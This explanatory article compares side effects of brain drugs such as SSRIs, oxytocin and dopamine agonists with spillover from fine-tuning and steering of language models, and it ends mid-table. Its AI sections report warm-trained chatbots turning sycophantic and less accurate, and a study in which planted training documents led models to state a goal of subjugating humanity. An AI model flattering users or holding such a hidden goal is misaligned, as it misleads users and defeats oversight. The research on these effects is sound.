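# Off-target effects of neuromodulators and of shared representations in neural networks

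## What is an off-target effect, and why compare brain chemistry with trained networks?

An off-target effect, or spillover, is a change that an intervention causes in a behaviour other than its target. Drugs that act on the brain have such effects. For example, a pill for depression can alter sleep or appetite. Edits to artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have them too. A chatbot retrained to sound friendlier can start to get facts wrong. Pharmacologists and AI researchers both try to forecast these effects. Whether the same kind of forecast can work for brains and networks is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how the spillover arises.

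### Two systems and the ways of intervening in them

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another by releasing chemicals. A neuromodulator is a chemical of this kind, such as serotonin or dopamine, that changes how neurons respond, and it often reaches many brain regions. It acts by binding to receptors, which are proteins on the cell. Most neuromodulators have several receptor subtypes, which differ in how they affect the cell and where they are found in the brain.

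The most familiar drugs of this kind are the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, or SSRIs, which doctors prescribe for depression. An SSRI blocks the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries released serotonin back into the cell it came from, so more serotonin stays outside, where receptors can respond to it. SSRIs also make people less aggressive, according to NC State's *Study: 'Moral Enhancement' Technologies Are Neither Feasible Nor Wise* (2017), a university press release. This effect may be welcome, but it is off-target because the drugs were prescribed to treat depression.

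A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers according to its weights, which are values learned in training. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as politeness or the language of a sentence. The model usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activations.

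Developers can change a finished model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data and alters the weights. They can also leave the weights alone and use activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

h′ = h + α · n̄ · v

where h is the activation at one layer, v is the direction for the behaviour in question, α sets the strength, and n̄ is a scaling factor that makes strengths comparable between layers. The sum is simple and its results are less so: steering a model to be more concise, they note, can also make it appear less expert.

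Friendly chatbots are an everyday example of an off-target effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' answers in a warmer tone while trying to keep the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. They asked each model factual and medical questions before and after fine-tuning. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plainly worded questions. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

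To test whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, clipped style. These models' error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before, so warmth is the more likely cause. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest scored nearly as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only these checks would have seen little wrong.

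### The objection to moral drugs

Philosophers and neuroscientists argued over this kind of spillover in people some years before anyone worried about it in chatbots. They were debating moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of a person's character, motives or behaviour, especially with drugs or brain stimulation. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu said that humanity urgently needed to improve its moral character and to pursue research into such methods. The candidates described in *Moral Neuroenhancement* (Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, 2017) included oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain, to increase trust and generosity, and changes to serotonin or testosterone to curb aggression.

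The philosopher David DeGrazia defended voluntary moral enhancement in 2014 and cited, among other evidence, work by the neuroscientist Molly Crockett. Crockett's published reply began with the limits of that evidence. People who took the SSRI citalopram had become less likely to judge it acceptable to harm one person to save many, and in an economic game they less often cut the payoffs of players who had treated others unfairly. These results fit the idea that serotonin makes harming others more aversive, but as far as Crockett knew, no laboratory had shown that the drug stops healthy people from assaulting anyone.

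Even if a single neurotransmitter did reliably reduce people's propensity to hurt each other, Crockett wrote, altering it could have side effects, because most neurotransmitters serve several functions and occur in many brain regions. Serotonin takes part in learning, emotion, vision, sexual behaviour, appetite, sleep, pain and memory as well as in social behaviour, and it acts through at least 17 types of receptor with distinct effects. A drug that shifts serotonin everywhere to improve conduct may therefore affect many other functions. Crockett thought better technology might reduce the problem, for instance a delivery system that reaches only certain receptor types in certain regions. But DeGrazia had argued that highly selective enhancement might pose a greater threat to freedom, so on Crockett's account reducing side effects could create another problem.

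The philosopher Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine were harsher. They reviewed four kinds of drug and three kinds of brain stimulation and concluded that moral enhancement was not feasible in the near future, because the available methods had either no morally enhancing effects or negative ones. In the NC State release, Dubljević called the techniques "blunt instruments". In *"Moral Enhancement" Is Science Fiction, not Science Fact*, an article for Scientific American, he compared using them to tuning clockwork with a hammer.

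These drugs are imprecise in different ways. Beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure, reduced implicit racist responses but dulled emotional responses in general. Amphetamines raised motivation for every sort of behaviour, moral or not. Oxytocin promoted trust within a person's own group and could reduce cooperation with outsiders. A more selective drug would not obviously help in the case of amphetamines, because if good and bad acts draw on the same motivation, a drug that raised only motivation would still strengthen both.

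Earp, Douglas and Savulescu make a version of this point, though they are more sympathetic to the project. Empathy can lead people to help one identifiable victim while neglecting a larger anonymous group, and it can exhaust the counsellors and nurses who feel it most. Increasing a single moral capacity therefore does not reliably make someone a better person, even if it has no other side effects. Earp and colleagues would rather strengthen the ability to judge when empathy is appropriate. Dubljević has a similar worry about moral judgement. In his view, it balances evaluations of the person, the act and its consequences, so boosting any one of them could upset the balance.

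### The same worry about trained models

AI developers routinely try to do with language models what the enhancers proposed doing with people. They train for a chosen character or set of values and need the rest of the model's behaviour to stay acceptable. The warm chatbots are one example of how that can fail. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was trained using reward signals, scores that determine which answers are reinforced. One of these signals turned out to give higher scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

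The developers had applied that reward only under the Nerdy instruction. But as mentions of goblins became more common under that instruction during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI suspects that later rounds of training, which reused some of the model's own outputs, then reinforced the habit.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more harmful off-target effect than the goblins. They trained two models on invented documents about fictitious characters, including Quanquer, who is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. After this training, the models showed no sign of wanting to conquer humanity. The researchers then fine-tuned them to express an interest in quantum mechanics, and the models began to state that their goal was to subjugate humanity. Across three such characters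 and both models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared when the researchers skipped the documents and did only the fine-tuning.

Hahm and colleagues planted these links themselves, so we cannot infer from their experiment how many similar links ordinary training data create. The experiment does show that a link between two behaviours can go unnoticed in a model until someone trains one of the behaviours.

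### One gene, several traits

Geneticists have dealt with one cause and many effects for much longer, and they have a word for it. Pleiotropy, which the German geneticist Ludwig Plate defined in 1910, is the phenomenon of one gene or one mutation affecting several traits. Mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, mainly a lung disease, also make men infertile. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, reviews the many attempts to sort such cases by their causes. The most useful here is one that Zhang himself proposed with Xionglei He in 2006:

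- In type I pleiotropy, the product of a gene has several molecular functions. Serum albumin, a blood protein, binds fatty acids and toxic by-products of metabolism, and it also takes part in the oxidation of nitric oxide.
- In type II pleiotropy, the product has one molecular function that several processes use. The yeast gene HIS7 encodes an enzyme with a single catalytic activity, and the cell needs that activity both to make histidine, an amino acid, and to make purine nucleotides, which are building blocks of DNA and RNA.

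He and Zhang asked which type accounts for most pleiotropy in yeast. They compared genes whose loss mattered in many environments with genes whose loss mattered in few. If type I were the main cause, the highly pleiotropic genes should have more molecular functions, but the two groups had similar numbers on average. The highly pleiotropic genes did take part in more biological processes, and their proteins appeared in more parts of the cell and had more interaction partners. He and Zhang concluded that most pleiotropy is type II.

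Zhang's review upholds that conclusion seventeen years later, though he is not a neutral judge of it. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* offers some support from a different method. It used computer models of metabolism in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, where one can block a single reaction and leave the others running. About 40% of the genes in these models catalyse more than one reaction, so there was ample opportunity to detect type I pleiotropy. Removing the *E. coli* gene purB, which serves two reactions, reduced the production of 18 cell components. Blocking only one of its reactions reduced 16, and blocking only the other reduced 10. Most of the damage therefore came from the many uses of a single reaction, and this pattern was typical in the simulations.

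It is harder to say how much pleiotropy there is overall. In the surveys that Zhang reviews, most genes affect few of the traits measured. The median is 7 of 279 cell-shape features in yeast, and 5 of 558 traits for human genes with at least one known association. He grants that the surveys miss weak effects and that the yeast figures may be too low. In *The many faces of pleiotropy* (2013), Paaby and Rockman had already pointed out that the yeast surveys leave out the 1,105 genes whose deletion kills the cell, and so changes every trait. With those genes included, it is no longer true that nearly all genes have few effects, because a large group affects every trait. Paaby and Rockman write that the right answer to any question about the extent of pleiotropy is "What do you mean?" Counting the side effects of a drug or a model edit raises the same problem, because the total depends on which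 behaviours are listed and how small a change the test can detect.

### Imprecise action and shared use

The two types of pleiotropy suggest a way to sort spillover. Suppose a researcher deletes a gene to remove one molecular function. If the gene is type I, the deletion also removes functions she didn't mean to touch. This is imprecise action, in which the intervention hits components other than the intended one. If the gene is type II, the deletion removes only the intended function, but several processes suffer because they all need it. This is shared use, in which the intended component itself serves several behaviours. A more precise intervention can prevent spillover from imprecise action, but not from shared use unless the researcher also picks a different target.

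Both causes have counterparts in drugs and in networks.

| Case | Intended component | Why other behaviours change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug binds a second receptor | The first receptor | The drug also acts on a receptor that nobody chose | Imprecise action |
| One receptor is present in many circuits | That receptor | Each circuit contributes to different behaviours | Shared use |
| The directions of two features overlap | One of the features | A push along one direction also shifts the reading of the other | Imprecise action |
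| Many behaviours draw on one feature | That feature | Each of those behaviours depends on it | Shared use |

Feature directions often overlap in neural networks because a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. When two directions overlap, activating one feature causes an unwanted shift in the reading of the other, called interference.

Experiments can sometimes show whether behaviours share a component. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examined three similar chatbot behaviours: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and flattering the user. If a single mechanism produced all three, steering along the direction for one should also change the others. In several models, steering along each direction mainly changed its own behaviour and had much smaller effects on the other two. Flattery and caving in were therefore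 largely separable, although most users would attribute them to the same fault. The smaller effects could come from overlapping directions or a minor shared component, and the steering test alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence often doesn't show whether an effect comes from shared use or imprecise action. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that in human writing a warm tone goes together with a reluctance to contradict, so that a model trained to be warm also becomes reluctant to contradict. If the model represents both as one thing, the errors would come from shared use. But the warm training answers also contained validating language, so the training may have taught agreement along with friendliness, which would be imprecise action. The goblins look like a mixture of the two. The reward favoured creature metaphors that no one had meant to encourage, which is imprecise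 action. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy setting, presumably because the same weights produce the model's answers with and without it.

The label also depends on the level at which one names the intended component. In 1938 the geneticist Hans Grüneberg classified pleiotropy by the number of products a gene has, and under his scheme albumin is one product with several uses. Xionglei He and Jianzhi Zhang count molecular functions instead, so under theirs the same protein is one product with several functions.

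Whether an SSRI acts precisely depends on which component is considered the intended one. If it is the serotonin transporter, the drug acts precisely, and its other effects are due to shared use, since the transporter regulates serotonin for many circuits. But if the benefit comes from a single receptor subtype and we treat that as the intended component, the drug acts imprecisely, because blocking the transporter also raises serotonin at many other subtypes.

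The precision of steering also depends on what counts as the target. If the target is a direction, steering is as precise as an intervention can be, because the formula adds only the vector v. If the target is a feature, v may overlap with the directions of a dozen other features. In fine-tuning, the target is hard to identify at all, because the developer specifies the behaviour she wants and the training procedure finds the weights.

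Crockett hopes better technology will narrow the target from serotonin as a whole to one receptor type in one region. Such a drug would spare other receptors and regions, but any behaviours that rely on that receptor type in that region would still change together.

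## Why does changing one neuromodulator change many behaviours?

Serotonin has different effects at different receptors and in different regions, as Crockett assumes in hoping to reach one receptor type in one region. These differences arise along the path from the cells that release serotonin to the circuits that produce behaviour.

### From a few cells to the whole brain

Fewer than 0.1% of the brain's neurons make serotonin, according to *Serotonin regulation of behavior via large-scale neuromodulation of serotonin receptor networks* (Salvan, Fonseca and colleagues, 2022). Most of them are in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster in the brainstem, and the nearby median raphe nucleus is another important source. The axons (output fibres) of these neurons branch so widely that serotonin reaches most of the brain. Changing the neurons' serotonin output therefore changes the supply to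 many circuits at once.

The cells make serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food, and pack it into small sacs called vesicles. The vesicles gather in swellings along the axon, and an electrical impulse makes some of them release their contents. At an ordinary synapse, the released chemical crosses a gap of tens of nanometres to receptors directly opposite and reaches one cell within about a millisecond. Neuromodulators mostly act by volume transmission instead. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) uses this term for signalling in which the chemical acts beyond any synaptic contact and can affect every cell that has receptors within reach.

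Dopamine is the best-studied example. The axons that release it take up about 3% of the volume of the striatum, a deep brain region involved in movement and reward. Only about 1% of the swellings on these axons form a synapse with another cell. But dopamine is spread unevenly through the striatum. Özçete and colleagues estimate that its concentration falls at least a millionfold, from hundreds of millimolar at the mouth of an opening vesicle to the nanomolar range, within micrometres and a few milliseconds.

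Researchers disagree about how far serotonin travels. *Coding principles and mechanisms of serotonergic transmission modes* (2025) cites electrode measurements that suggest a range of about 20 micrometres, but its own imaging showed serotonin tightly confined around individual release sites. Zheng, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found similar confinement in *Optical insights into spatial precision and release heterogeneity of neuromodulatory transmission*. They put a fluorescent serotonin sensor into neurons in slices of mouse and rat brain, and into human neurons grown from skin cells, then triggered release with brief trains of electrical pulses. In every preparation, the signal fell by nearly two thirds with each 0.7 micrometres or so of distance from the release site. Oxytocin behaved similarly. When the researchers puffed serotonin onto a cell from outside, the signal was more diffuse,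 so an uneven distribution of sensors cannot explain why the signal was concentrated around release sites.

These were short bursts in isolated tissue, and serotonin may spread further during sustained firing or when an SSRI blocks its removal. In *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) think that only large 3D electron microscope reconstructions will settle how many release sites are synaptic.

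The dispute may not matter much for side effects. Even if serotonin moves less than a micrometre from each release site, axons release it in a great many circuits. A drug that binds receptors directly does not depend on release sites, because the bloodstream carries it throughout the brain.

### One chemical, many receptors

Serotonin's effect on a cell depends on which receptor it binds to. Salvan and colleagues count 14 receptor types in seven families (Crockett's figure of at least 17 comes from a different count). The receptors' names begin with 5-HT, serotonin's chemical abbreviation. The 5-HT3 receptor is an ion channel that excites the cell within milliseconds. The other families act more slowly, through chains of chemical signals inside the cell. Of these slower receptors, 5-HT1A makes a neuron less likely to fire, while others, such as 5-HT4, tend to increase its activity.

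Receptors also differ in affinity, which is how tightly they bind the chemical. Pharmacologists express this as K, the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied. When binding has settled, the occupied fraction at concentration c is

occupied fraction = c / (c + K)

Early measurements put K, the concentration at which dopamine occupies half of the receptors, at about 25 nanomolar for the D2 receptor and about 1,000 nanomolar for D1. At 25 nanomolar, dopamine would therefore occupy half of the D2 receptors but only 2.4% of the D1 receptors. At 1,000 nanomolar it would occupy 98% of D2 and half of D1, so any increase beyond that would act mostly through D1. The two receptors have opposite effects on signalling inside the cell, and in the striatum they are largely on different neurons, which form separate pathways. A larger dose can therefore change which circuits respond as well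 as how strongly they respond. Real dopamine pulses are too brief for binding to settle fully, so these percentages are only a guide.

Some receptors for a neuromodulator sit on the cells that release it. Raphe neurons, for example, release serotonin and carry 5-HT1A receptors, which reduce the neurons' firing when serotonin builds up around them. A first dose of an SSRI can trigger this feedback and, in some measurements, lower serotonin outside the cells at least for a while, even though the drug blocks the transporter that clears serotonin from there.

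Regions carry these receptors in different mixtures, so a widely released chemical can still act specifically. The same rise in serotonin can quieten a region rich in one receptor and excite a region rich in another. The mixture within a single cell matters too. The Picower Institute, a neuroscience centre at MIT, describes experiments by Steve Flavell's laboratory on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and six serotonin receptors. Flavell's team deleted the receptors in every possible combination, observed how each worm searched for food, and mapped which neurons carried which receptors. The receptors interacted, so the effect of removing one could depend on which others were present. A drug designer may therefore be unable to predict a drug's effect by adding up its effects on individual receptors.

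### Known wiring, changeable behaviour

A complete wiring diagram would not remove the problem. The classic demonstration is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles. Neuroscientists have mapped its connections cell by cell. It produces two main rhythms, a fast one that filters food and a slower one that moves the teeth that grind it.

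Dopamine, serotonin and many other modulators each produce a different version of the rhythms when researchers bathe the ganglion in them. They change how readily each neuron fires and how strong the existing connections are, without adding or removing any connections. Dopamine, for instance, excites some neurons in the fast circuit and inhibits others. Some neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other.

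That last result is a clear example of shared use. A neuron that takes part in both rhythms contributes to both filtering and chewing, so even a change confined to that neuron can affect both. Whether it does depends on which modulators are present, and the diagram doesn't show them.

### The serotonin receptor networks

Nobody can map a human brain neuron by neuron, so Salvan and colleagues worked at the level of regions. They took published maps of where the brain expresses the gene for each serotonin receptor and asked whether activity in brain scans followed those maps. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the maps, the method describes the activity at time t as

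activity(t) ≈ a₁(t) · m₁ + a₂(t) · m₂ + …

and estimates the amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on for each moment. A rise in a₁ means that regions rich in the first receptor have become more active together. The researchers call each such pattern a serotonin receptor network. A second step measures how closely each region follows each network.

They first applied this to existing scans of anaesthetised mice. Eight mice had a light-sensitive protein in the serotonin neurons of the dorsal raphe, so blue light through an optical fibre made those neurons fire. Four control mice received the light but lacked the protein. Each run alternated 20 seconds of stimulation with 40 seconds of rest, six times.

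The networks responded differently to the same stimulation. Those for 5-HT1A and 5-HT2C became more active than in the controls, while the two for components of the 5-HT3 receptor became less active. Activity in the 5-HT1B network first fell and then rose. A receptor's effect on a single cell was a poor predictor of the response of the regions that carry it, since 5-HT1A inhibits cells and 5-HT3 excites them. The 5-HT3 result may be because many of these receptors sit on neurons that inhibit their neighbours, so exciting those neurons makes the region less active.

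The next test was closer to a prediction. Earlier work had identified three receptors as important in the response to the SSRI fluoxetine (Prozac), and the researchers predicted that the drug would change the responses of those three receptors' networks. In six mice, it weakened the responses of the 5-HT1A and 5-HT1B networks and strengthened that of the 5-HT4 network. The researchers describe these opposite effects as surprising in one passage and as predicted by earlier pharmacology in another. They tested statistically only whether the three networks would change, not the direction of each change.

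For people, Salvan and colleagues used resting brain scans from 812 healthy adults aged 22 to 35, along with 45 measures of thinking, mood and behaviour. They searched for combinations of network measures that went together with combinations of behavioural measures, and found two:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Receptor networks | 5-HT1A, 5-HT1F, 5-HT2C | 5-HT1A, 5-HT4 |
| Main regions | Amygdala, temporal cortex | Parietal cortex, rolandic operculum |
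| Behaviour | Impatience for rewards, antisocial problems, anger | Slower responses to reward, depression, panic and sadness |
| Correlation | 0.42 | 0.39 |

These patterns match an old division in serotonin research between restraint of impulses and sensitivity to bad outcomes. They also suggest why even a selective drug might have broad effects, since the 5-HT1A network appears in both patterns. When the researchers tested receptors one at a time on a smaller set of behaviours, only the link between impatience and the 5-HT1A network in the amygdala survived correction for the number of tests. Mixtures of receptors therefore seem to track behaviour better than single receptors.

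The correlations would probably be weaker in new people, because the method picks whichever combinations correlate most strongly in the sample. The human gene maps were averages from two donated brains, so the study could not measure anyone's own receptors. The receptors of different neuromodulators also overlap in the brain. When the researchers adjusted the mouse results for 25 maps of dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine receptors, the serotonin networks still responded to stimulation, but some of the responses changed size or sign. The study is good evidence that one burst of serotonin has different effects across the brain, but it can't yet be used to predict how a particular drug will change a particular person.

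### Citalopram, harm and unfairness

Experiments with people can directly test how raising serotonin affects behaviour. In the citalopram study that DeGrazia cited, published in 2010, Crockett and colleagues predicted that raising serotonin would make people less willing to approve of harm. They had two reasons: serotonin seemed to help animals and people hold back when something bad was likely, and imagining harm to others engages brain regions that receive a lot of serotonin.

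According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, 24 healthy volunteers took citalopram, a drug that raises serotonin, and a placebo on different occasions, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. The volunteers judged dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that citalopram lowered approval of the killing only when it was up close and emotionally vivid, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. Volunteers with high empathy scores accounted for almost all of the effect.

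The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Citalopram made people reject fewer unfair offers. Two years earlier, the same laboratory had lowered serotonin in 20 volunteers by depleting their tryptophan, and those volunteers had rejected more unfair offers. Opposite changes in serotonin had opposite effects on the same behaviour, which strengthens the case that serotonin was the cause.

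Crockett's group interpreted both results as aversion to harm, because pushing the man kills him and rejecting an offer costs the other player money. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan objected that refusing to push the man leaves five others to die. In their view, the drug had impaired moral judgement by subjecting it to emotion, and they called serotonin a "moral de-enhancer". They also asked whether Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on an aeroplane in 2009, would have done so if he had been averse to harming others.

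Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, replied that the evidence concerned hypothetical harm to innocent people, whereas hardly anyone thinks it wrong to stop a terrorist. They added that the drug had made no difference to people low in empathy, and that Schuringa may have been one of them. Their main reply was that everyone already has some level of serotonin, so if a higher level makes moral judgement worse, that is an argument for lowering it, unless the present level happens to be ideal.

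The argument depends on what "harm" includes. Citalopram may have made the volunteers more reluctant to harm someone directly, without making them care more about how many people are harmed overall. Alternatively, it may have made them hesitate before acting in general, and they said no to pushing someone because it is an action.

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) dealt with that possibility by using real electric shocks. They gave 89 healthy volunteers a single dose of either citalopram or a placebo. Each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks were for the volunteer in some trials and for an anonymous stranger in others. Volunteers sometimes had to press a key to increase the shocks and sometimes to reduce them, so general hesitation would affect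 these two kinds of trial differently.

The researchers modelled each choice with a parameter κ, which runs from 0 for someone indifferent to shocks to 1 for someone who would give up any amount of money to avoid them. Leaving out a correction for people's extra dislike of losses, the value of switching to the other option is

ΔV = (1 − κ) · Δm − κ · Δs

where Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks. A volunteer is indifferent when ΔV is zero, which happens when the money per shock equals κ / (1 − κ). The model predicted 84% of choices correctly.

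Citalopram raised the price at which people would accept a shock to themselves from 35 to 60 pence, and a shock to a stranger from 44 to 73 pence. The paper says these prices nearly doubled, but they rose by about 70%. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug delivered about 30 fewer shocks to themselves and 35 fewer to the stranger. General hesitation did not explain the difference, and neither did pain thresholds, which were unchanged.

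The 2015 paper attributes the similar increases for self and stranger to a general process that weighs bad outcomes against good ones. In their 2013 review, Siegel and Crockett had proposed that serotonin makes people value others' outcomes more, but that alone should have raised the price of shocks to strangers more than the price of shocks to oneself. If the 2015 explanation is right, a drug meant to make people kinder by acting on this general process would also make them more cautious on their own behalf, however precisely it targeted the process.

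Not every effect of citalopram is so easily explained. In *Serotonin enhances the impact of health information on food choice* (Vlaev, Crockett and colleagues, 2017), 27 people gave more weight to health when choosing food after a single dose. This could be the same weighing process applied to food. But in *Diminished neural processing of aversive and rewarding stimuli*, a study of 45 people in three groups, a week of citalopram reduced the brain's response to chocolate and to unpleasant tastes and pictures. A drug that makes bad outcomes count for more would not obviously do that, although a week of treatment differs from a single dose. Some of these effects may instead come from the drug's imprecise action, through receptors that play no part in harm aversion.

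Crockett and colleagues correctly predicted the main effect and its direction in both experiments. They based their predictions on serotonin's role in related behaviours, without using a receptor map.

The 2015 paper reports a second successful prediction, about dopamine. The researchers gave 86 other volunteers either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. On placebo, people demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Levodopa shrank this gap, as the researchers expected, and people on the drug gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. The effect was weaker than citalopram's (p = 0.04).

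### Oxytocin, trust and one's own group

The intended effect of oxytocin is itself in doubt. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo before a trust game. In the game, an investor sends money to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to return. The 29 investors on oxytocin sent 17% more on average than the 29 on placebo, and 45% of them sent the maximum, compared with 21% on placebo. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* recounts that the researchers also ran a separate experiment in which oxytocin did not make people gamble more when no other person was involved. The effect therefore seemed specific to trust.

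Other groups struggled to repeat it, and the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that six studies had failed by 2015. A related experiment had measured trust by whether people sealed an envelope containing confidential answers about themselves, and had reported a very large effect of oxytocin. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) tried twice to reproduce that result, the first time with 95 people. They found no significant effect, which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

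The senior researcher from Kosfeld's team then joined a large, preregistered replication. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published the results in 2020 and wrote that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

The evidence for oxytocin's apparent side effect, favouritism towards one's own group, has held up a little better. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found this favouritism in a series of experiments, sometimes together with defensive aggression towards a rival group. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (2022) describes a typical result, in which Dutch participants on oxytocin said they liked Dutch people more, while their liking for people from rival nations stayed the same. A meta-analysis cited in *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* similarly found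 that oxytocin increased trust towards one's own group and did not change trust towards outsiders.

This pattern has exceptions. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* notes that oxytocin has also increased empathy for outsiders' pain. In *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants’ responses* (2022), participants on oxytocin liked outsiders more and cooperated with them more after receiving positive feedback from them. The researchers suggest that oxytocin makes people more sensitive to whatever social cues are present. This study involved a friendly response from outsiders, whereas De Dreu's experiments involved competition between groups.

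If they are right, the favouritism is due to shared use. One process, attention to social cues, would produce warmth in one setting and hostility in another, and a more precise drug that acted on that process would still produce both. It is less likely that the favouritism arises because oxytocin acts on several receptor subtypes, since it has only one receptor of its own, though it also binds to the receptors for vasopressin, a closely related hormone. But the experiments were mostly small, and the trust result is a reason to be cautious about relying on them.

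De Dreu's team had some reason to expect favouritism, because oxytocin promotes both the care of young and their defence against intruders in many mammals, and the team thought people might show a similar combination. The 2005 trust study gave no reason to expect it, because its players were anonymous strangers with no group to favour.

### Dopamine agonists and gambling

Doctors found the third side effect in patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys neurons that supply dopamine to the part of the striatum that controls movement. Drugs called dopamine agonists activate dopamine receptors directly, so they can restore movement even after many of those neurons have died. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which psychiatrists call impulse control disorders.

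Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, measured how common they were in 3,090 patients. As NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains, the researchers picked patients at random during clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them. The interviewers did not know what medication each patient took. A manufacturer supported the study. When the researchers first presented the results, MDedge, a medical news site, reported that 17% of patients on an agonist had at least one of the disorders, against 7% of the others. The odds were 2.72 times as high. All four disorders were more common:

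| Disorder | On an agonist | Not on an agonist | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |

A survey taken at one time cannot prove that the drugs caused the disorders, because patients on agonists may differ from other patients in other ways. Later studies make a causal link more likely. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* found the disorders in 12.7% of 613 Spanish patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson’s. Among the patients, the risk rose with the dose of agonist and was higher in those who had been impulsive before they fell ill, so the drug is not the only factor.

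Another study followed 411 patients, many of them on agonists. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought* reports that about 45% developed a disorder within five years. This is far above the 17% in the North American survey, partly because it includes everyone affected at any point in the five years, whereas the survey counted only current cases.

The likely cause is that the drugs act on more than the intended pathway. Doctors want to activate receptors in the movement pathway, but Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* that treatment also acts on receptors in the reward pathway, which is involved in addiction. The disease often damages the reward pathway less, so a dose that restores movement may overstimulate it. An agonist also keeps activating its receptors whether or not the patient's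 own neurons are firing, which obscures the bursts and pauses that normally accompany rewards. As with SSRIs, the label depends on how the target is defined. If the target is the receptor, wherever it is in the brain, this is shared use.

Researchers had linked dopamine to reward and addiction for decades, so they could have guessed the general kind of side effect. But the early evidence came mostly from case reports and small samples of patients already taking the drugs, not from a prediction.

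## Why does changing one part of a trained network change many behaviours?

Engineers can read every weight in a trained network, record every activation and repeat any run, so they know it even more completely than neuroscientists know the crab's stomach ganglion. Changing one part still affects other behaviours, because overlapping features interfere with each other and because different behaviours use the same feature. Phrases like "shared features in superposition" combine these two causes, but either can happen without the other.

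Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of activations called the residual stream, and each layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it. Some of the layers, called MLPs, consist of simple units called neurons, which have little in common with nerve cells. Each MLP neuron computes one number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the stream.

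### When directions overlap

Suppose f₁, f₂ and so on are the directions of a model's features, each with length 1, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the strengths at which the features are present. The activation is then

h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product f_j · h, which measures how far h extends along f_j. Raising feature i by one adds f_i to h, so the reading of feature j changes by

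f_j · f_i = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If they are perpendicular, the change is zero.

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose a network nevertheless stores five features there, A to E, spaced evenly around a circle at 72° intervals. Raising A by one has these effects:

| Feature | Angle from A | Change in reading | Reading after the threshold |
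|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | +1.00 | 0.69 |
| B and E | 72° | +0.31 | 0 |
| C and D | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

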